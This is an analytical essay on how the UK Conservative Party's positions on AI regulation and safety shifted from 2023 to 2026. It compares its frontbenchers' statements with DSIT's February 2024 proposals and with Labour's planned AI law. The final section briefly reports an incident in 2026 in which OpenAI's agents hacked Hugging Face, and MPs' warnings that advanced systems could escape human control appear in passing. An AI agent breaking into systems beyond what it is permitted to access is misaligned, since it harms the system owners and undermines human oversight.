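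Rachel Reeves, the chancellor, proved Griffith right about capital gains tax in her Budget of 30 October 2024, which raised the main rates from 10 and 20 per cent to 18 and 24 per cent. Founders who sell their companies pay a reduced rate on up to £1 million of gains over a lifetime, and she raised that rate in two steps from 10 to 18 per cent. Founders and their early backers therefore keep less of the gain from a sale, which was a reasonable concern for a technology spokesman. Griffith was writing too early to offer evidence on how many of them invested less or left the country as a result.

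He was wrong to fear for the research credits. The Treasury promised alongside the Budget to keep the main reliefs at their existing rates. The Conservatives had themselves cut the credits for smaller companies in November 2022, when Griffith was a Treasury minister. In March 2024 Hunt also announced the end of the special tax regime for foreign-domiciled residents, although Reeves later made its replacement stricter.

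Kyle told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that the same Budget increased DSIT's research funding by 8.5 per cent in real terms. In September Griffith had asked him to match the Conservatives' promise of 10 per cent over a whole Parliament.

### Online rules

Riots broke out in England in late July and early August 2024 after false claims spread online about who had killed three girls in Southport. Starmer said the government would have to look more broadly at social media, and Sadiq Khan, Labour's mayor of London, said the Online Safety Act was not fit for purpose. Griffith accused Labour politicians of making technology "the scapegoat" and of wanting to ban things online that were lawful offline. He warned against a technological version of the Dangerous Dogs Act, a 1991 law that became a well-known example of rushed legislation.

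Griffith's argument left room for some regulation. He defended the Online Safety Act, which the Conservatives had passed in 2023, saying that the internet must never be a safe space for criminals and that children in particular needed protection. The Act requires platforms to deal with illegal content and to protect children. An earlier draft also included duties on content that was legal but harmful to adults, but the Conservatives had removed them, so he was defending limits his party had already set.

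He was also right that much of the Act was untested, since platforms' duties on illegal content did not take effect until March 2025. But in July 2025 the Commons science committee concluded that the Act would have made little difference to the misinformation behind the riots even if it had been fully in force. That weakened the case for waiting to see how the Act worked, though not Griffith's objection to banning lawful speech. While he was in the post, Labour did not rush through the emergency law on online speech that he feared.

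### The charge of luddism

In the August article, Griffith used these complaints and the planned AI law to accuse Labour of an attitude that would be more familiar to "a machine-breaking luddite" than to a government serious about technology. The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s. Griffith argued that socialist governments had a long history of being on the wrong side of technological change, and noted that ministers had stopped calling Britain a "science and tech superpower".

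Griffith's examples had different causes. Labour cancelled the computing projects to save money and increased capital gains tax to raise revenue. Its AI law and the talk of online rules concerned safety. Each might have harmed the technology industry, but a government can make all of those choices without being hostile to technology. When the Lords committee asked Kyle whether the superpower ambition had disappeared, he said it had "certainly not".

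Griffith also left out the main evidence against him. On 26 July, less than four weeks before Griffith's article appeared, Kyle had announced the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme to use AI to raise growth and improve public services. Kyle asked Matt Clifford, an investor who had helped organise the Bletchley summit, to draw it up. DSIT told reporters that the plan would also look at how to improve the country's computing infrastructure, and The Independent reported this in the same article as Griffith's criticism.

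Griffith could have criticised the plan on the same grounds Kyle had used, because in August it was also an unfunded announcement. After Griffith had left the role, Clifford published fifty recommendations in January 2025, including expanding the AI Research Resource at least twentyfold by 2030. The Spending Review funded that expansion in June.

In the September debate Griffith offered a better explanation for the loss of the Edinburgh computer. He called it "a project that the Treasury never loved" and urged Kyle to "lock horns" with the Treasury, as he said Conservative ministers had done. Womersley compared the decision with Sunak's cancellation of part of the HS2 railway and said it showed that the Treasury was "very much in charge". Treasury reluctance explains the cancellation without assuming that Labour was hostile to technology, and helps to explain why the Conservatives had left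 office without securing the money.

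## Conservative policy on AI safety before and after losing office

The Conservatives had promised the computers that Labour cancelled. They had also made a case for a law much like the one Griffith attacked six months later in his August article.

On 9 November 2023, a week after the Bletchley summit, Donelan told the Commons that AI brought "potentially grave risks", and that ministers could not dismiss experts who warned of humans losing control of it. Labour's Matt Rodda asked what would compel a new company to join the voluntary scheme, or stop an existing member from leaving. Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the science committee, urged her to take the last chance to legislate before an election, so that other countries did not set the rules. Donelan replied that a bill would take about a year, while the next models would arrive within six months, according to Parallel Parliament's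 transcript of the session, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023). She wanted to understand the risks before writing solutions into law, but she also said, "Absolutely, we will eventually have to legislate".

Griffith joined her department four days later. In a late November interview with City A.M. (*Firmer AI rules could deliver investment boost, says science minister*), he said Britain needed "some regulation, some guardrails to make artificial intelligence investable at scale". He thought capital was "rarely the limiting factor" and that investors needed more certainty about the rules.

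That is close to the opposite of what he told ConservativeHome's readers nine months later, though he may have meant something milder than a law. He was also talking about drones and clean aviation, and that day DSIT announced three "sandboxes", schemes that let companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, had just ruled out a law in the short term.

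### The case for binding requirements

The party's most detailed thinking is in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's consultation response of 6 February 2024. The general policy was to leave AI to existing regulators, each applying the same five principles in its own field. The department explained why this might not work for the most capable general-purpose models. Hospitals and recruiters might use the same model, so no single regulator is responsible for it, and one flaw can do harm in both places. The organisations using the model may struggle to find the flaw because another company built it.

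In a hypothetical example from DSIT, an accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool from a British software company, which built it on a foreign model trained on biased data. A rejected candidate then brings a discrimination claim. Equality law tends to put the liability on the accountancy firm, which had no part in training the model. DSIT thought such cases could put British companies off using AI.

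On this view, duties on a few large developers would protect the many businesses that buy from them, so ministers could call the argument a "pro-innovation case". Griffith's article discussed only the effect on the AI companies.

| | Conservative government, February 2024 | Labour, May to October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who would have duties | The "small number" of developers of the most powerful general-purpose systems | The "handful of companies" developing the most powerful models |
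| How to identify the models | Adjustable thresholds, based at first on training computation and tests of capability | A capability threshold, with no level given |
| Possible duties | Transparency about training data, risk management, corporate governance, action on misuse and bias | Notice before training, safety tests, information security |
| AI Safety Institute | Tests models by agreement; "not a regulator" | A basis in statute and a stronger role |
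| Businesses using AI | Existing regulators | No new rules |
| Timing | Once certain conditions were met | After a consultation promised "shortly" |

Both plans targeted the same companies. The Conservatives had thought harder about how to identify the models, and their idea of combining two measures and adjusting them over time would have been worth pressing Kyle on. Their list of duties was also broader in places, since Labour's did not include bias or training data. The EU AI Act, by contrast, requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Labour's plan was firmer about testing, though DSIT also saw an "emerging consensus" on the need to explore tests before release.

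The main difference was timing. DSIT said the government would consider a law only if it was not confident that "all relevant parties" would carry out their voluntary promises effectively, existing legal powers could not deal with the risks, and it had found measures that reduced the risks significantly "without unduly dampening innovation and competition". DSIT said that binding rules introduced too soon, "even if highly targeted", could miss the real risks, go out of date or stifle innovation.

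Ministers had set no date and no measure of success, so they could have put off a law for years under these conditions. But "all relevant parties" is a demanding standard for a voluntary scheme, and the scheme would have failed it if a single important developer had refused to cooperate.

The prospect of a law caused no obvious quarrel with the industry. The UK government's press release *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership* quotes Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, one of the companies Griffith later feared losing, welcoming the announcement. This is weak evidence, because governments choose friendly quotations, and Ibrahim praised the support for regulators without mentioning binding requirements. An adviser at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, more directly welcomed the "firm recognition that new legislation will be needed".

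### Drafting in the spring of 2024

On 15 April Bloomberg reported that DSIT officials had begun work on such a law. Bloomberg Law's *UK Starts Drafting AI Regulations for Most Powerful Models* (2024) attributed this to unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said the work was at an early stage and no bill was imminent. They expected the government to hold off on a consultation until after France hosted an AI summit, which took place in February 2025. The Financial Times had the story first, according to the longer version in The Star, *UK starts drafting AI regulations for most powerful models*. Asked about it, Sunak's spokesman said that Britain was in no rush but that all countries would eventually need "some form of AI legislation".

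A peer then asked in a written question what DSIT was doing to draft a law. Viscount Camrose answered on 1 May without confirming or denying that drafting had started. He pointed to the "initial thinking" of February and repeated that the government would not rush to regulate before it had "a mature understanding of risk". The claim that officials were drafting a law therefore rests on anonymous sources, though it fits ministers' public statements.

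Griffith and Saqib Bhatti, a junior minister who later became his deputy in opposition, answered questions in the Commons on 22 May, hours before Sunak called the election. Griffith praised the work begun at Bletchley on the risks of AI. Rodda then said that developers had refused to share information with the AI Safety Institute, leaving it "toothless", and asked for binding rules. Bhatti rejected that description. According to the transcript on Streetguide, he added that "of course at some point we will legislate" and complained that Labour could not say what it would legislate for.

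In a debate on the Seoul summit the next day, Labour's Chris Bryant said companies would have to report before training a model above a capability threshold, test it for safety and keep it secure. Bhatti said this contained "no robust detail". In Streetguide's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), he also says the government would "not be afraid to legislate when the time is right", and twice calls safety an enabler of growth.

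### Whether Griffith contradicted his party

Three months later Griffith described Labour's plan as "EU-style regulations". If the label fitted Labour's plan, it also fitted his own government's. In June *AI regulation in the UK* (2024), from the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, had noted that both parties showed some support for duties on the most powerful models. Four weeks before Griffith's article, *In the UK's plans for AI, Brussels still looms large* (2024), from the think tank Centre for European Reform, noted that Labour, unlike the EU, wanted to regulate only the makers of general-purpose models. The Conservatives had also wanted to regulate only those makers in February.

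Labour ministers saw their law as a continuation of Conservative work. In a written answer on 14 October, Clark said the law would build on the voluntary promises companies had made at Bletchley and Seoul.

Griffith's defence is that he objected to "premature" regulation, a word Camrose had also used in November 2023, and that his party had always said it was too early. In the summer of 2024, a Conservative could also reasonably want to see whether companies kept their safety promises before replacing those promises with legal duties. At Seoul, 16 companies had just promised to publish safety frameworks before the French summit and, in the most extreme cases, to hold back models whose risks they could not control. Labour had not shown that these promises had failed.

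This defence shows that Griffith was consistent about when to regulate, although the gap between the parties on timing was smaller than he made it sound. If Bloomberg's sources were right, a re-elected Conservative government might have opened its own consultation in 2025. His comparison with Brussels was still inconsistent, because a minister who supports passing a narrow law later can call it premature but can hardly call it a copy of a "widely discredited" foreign system.

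Griffith could have avoided the problem by using his old department's conditions and asking Kyle which of them Labour thought had been met, and on what evidence. Kyle would have found that harder to dismiss than a question about whether he had spoken to his European counterparts.

### What Griffith left out

Griffith's statements in opposition do not describe the dangers of frontier models. His August article mentions "new or asymmetric adversaries", but only as a problem that AI and other technologies could help to solve. He does not mention Bletchley, the AI Safety Institute or the February proposals. None of his seven written questions on AI in the Beyond the Vote archive concerns model safety. The only new subject in September was whether Kyle had talked to Apple, Google and Microsoft about the availability of consumer AI tools.

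He also did not discuss AI safety in his Commons speech of 2 September, as recorded in Parallel Parliament. The only worry about new technology he discussed was its effect on public-sector workers, and he advised Kyle to "filter out naysayers" even if they were the unions that funded Labour. He claimed credit for the Conservatives' spending on AI in hospitals but not for the world's first AI safety summit, the achievement his colleagues mentioned most often.

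He also never said when a law would be justified. "Premature" implies that the right time will come, and Bhatti had promised in May, speaking for the Conservative front bench, that it would. Because the August article left this out, readers could easily have concluded that the Conservatives opposed such a law altogether.

This is partly because Griffith was writing for party activists and had many other complaints to make. The record contains no evidence that he had stopped believing in the risks he spoke of as a minister. An opposition spokesman also has little reason to remind people that his own government was planning something similar.

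### Mak and the charge of red tape

Alan Mak replaced Griffith in November 2024 and went further. When Labour published Clifford's recommendations in January 2025, Mak wrote in *Labour is squandering Britain’s lead on the AI revolution* that regulation should be "a last resort rather than a first" and accused Labour of holding the sector back with "red tape and suspicion". He called Britain's freedom from the EU AI Act a benefit of Brexit.

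"Last resort" could be a blunt summary of the February 2024 conditions. But Mak also praised the "proportionate regulatory base" that the Conservatives had left, a framework whose gaps DSIT had described a year earlier. He named no Labour regulation of AI, as Labour had introduced none. Much of his case was about tax, the cancelled computers and a plan he found vague.

The Conservatives still claimed credit for the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley. Replying to Kyle in the Commons the same month, Alan Mak mentioned it alongside the size of the British AI market and the Nobel prize won by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, treating it as another sign of national success in technology. He also accused Kyle, as Griffith had, of aligning Britain with the EU.

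### The front bench under Lopez

Julia Lopez took over from Mak on 22 July 2025. She had been minister for data and digital infrastructure in the same department while Griffith was science minister. Her junior colleague Ben Spencer spoke for the party when MPs debated AI safety on 10 December 2025.

Iqbal Mohamed, the MP who had secured the debate, wanted an AI bill and warned that advanced systems could escape human control. Another speaker called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until humans could understand and control it. The Liberal Democrat spokesperson asked when the government's bill would appear and said "We really need it", according to the transcript at Westminster Brief.

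In Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025), Spencer complained that Labour had promised binding regulation and then "repeatedly kicked" the can down the road. He said the uncertainty was damaging public confidence and having a "chilling" effect on investment. Griffith had used the word "chilling" about the law itself. Spencer's argument was easier to defend by then, and close to what Griffith had said about certainty as a minister in 2023. But a party that wants certainty ought to say which outcome it prefers, and Spencer neither asked for a bill nor opposed one. He only advised against following the EU.

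He was more willing to regulate harms people were already suffering. He welcomed action against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, pressed the minister on whether the Online Safety Act covered chatbots that encourage suicide, and said "We clearly need to go further" on these and on faked political content. The Conservatives, then, still supported action on consumer harms, even as they complained about red tape. Griffith had also defended the Online Safety Act in the article that attacked the AI law.

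The party's position had changed more on the most powerful models. When other MPs raised existential risks, Spencer turned to defence, saying it was "naive at best and dangerous at worst" to expect hostile states to observe international protocols on AI. In November 2023 Donelan had called an international approach "absolutely essential" and was proud that China had signed the Bletchley declaration. The two positions can be reconciled, since a country can sign declarations and still prepare for others to break them. But Donelan had treated loss of control as a problem for governments to work on together, while Spencer said Britain must develop its own capabilities "at speed". He also said that AI "must always be the agent and never the principal", but did not explain how to ensure this.

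### The position in autumn 2026

After the government abolished DSIT in July 2026, the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, abolished the separate post of shadow science secretary on 31 August, which left no one in the shadow cabinet whose whole job was science and technology. Lopez became interim spokesperson for business, innovation, science and trade, taking the business brief from Griffith, who moved to the Treasury brief. Labour had meanwhile given AI more prominence. In a letter of 4 September, published by the House of Commons, Onwurah congratulated Narayan on becoming a minister for AI who attends Cabinet.

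Spencer's speech came seven months before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, so it can't show whether that incident changed the party's position on a law. Under the conditions the Conservatives set in February 2024, the incident should at least have led them to reconsider whether voluntary promises were enough.

Griffith's general views on regulation had not softened by September 2025, when he was still shadow business secretary. Speaking about pubs and hotels in a Commons debate recorded by Parallel Parliament, he said that "We cannot tax, regulate or spend our way to growth" and that it was often best for the state to stay out of the way. These remarks do not show whether he would apply the same principle to frontier AI after the events of 2026.
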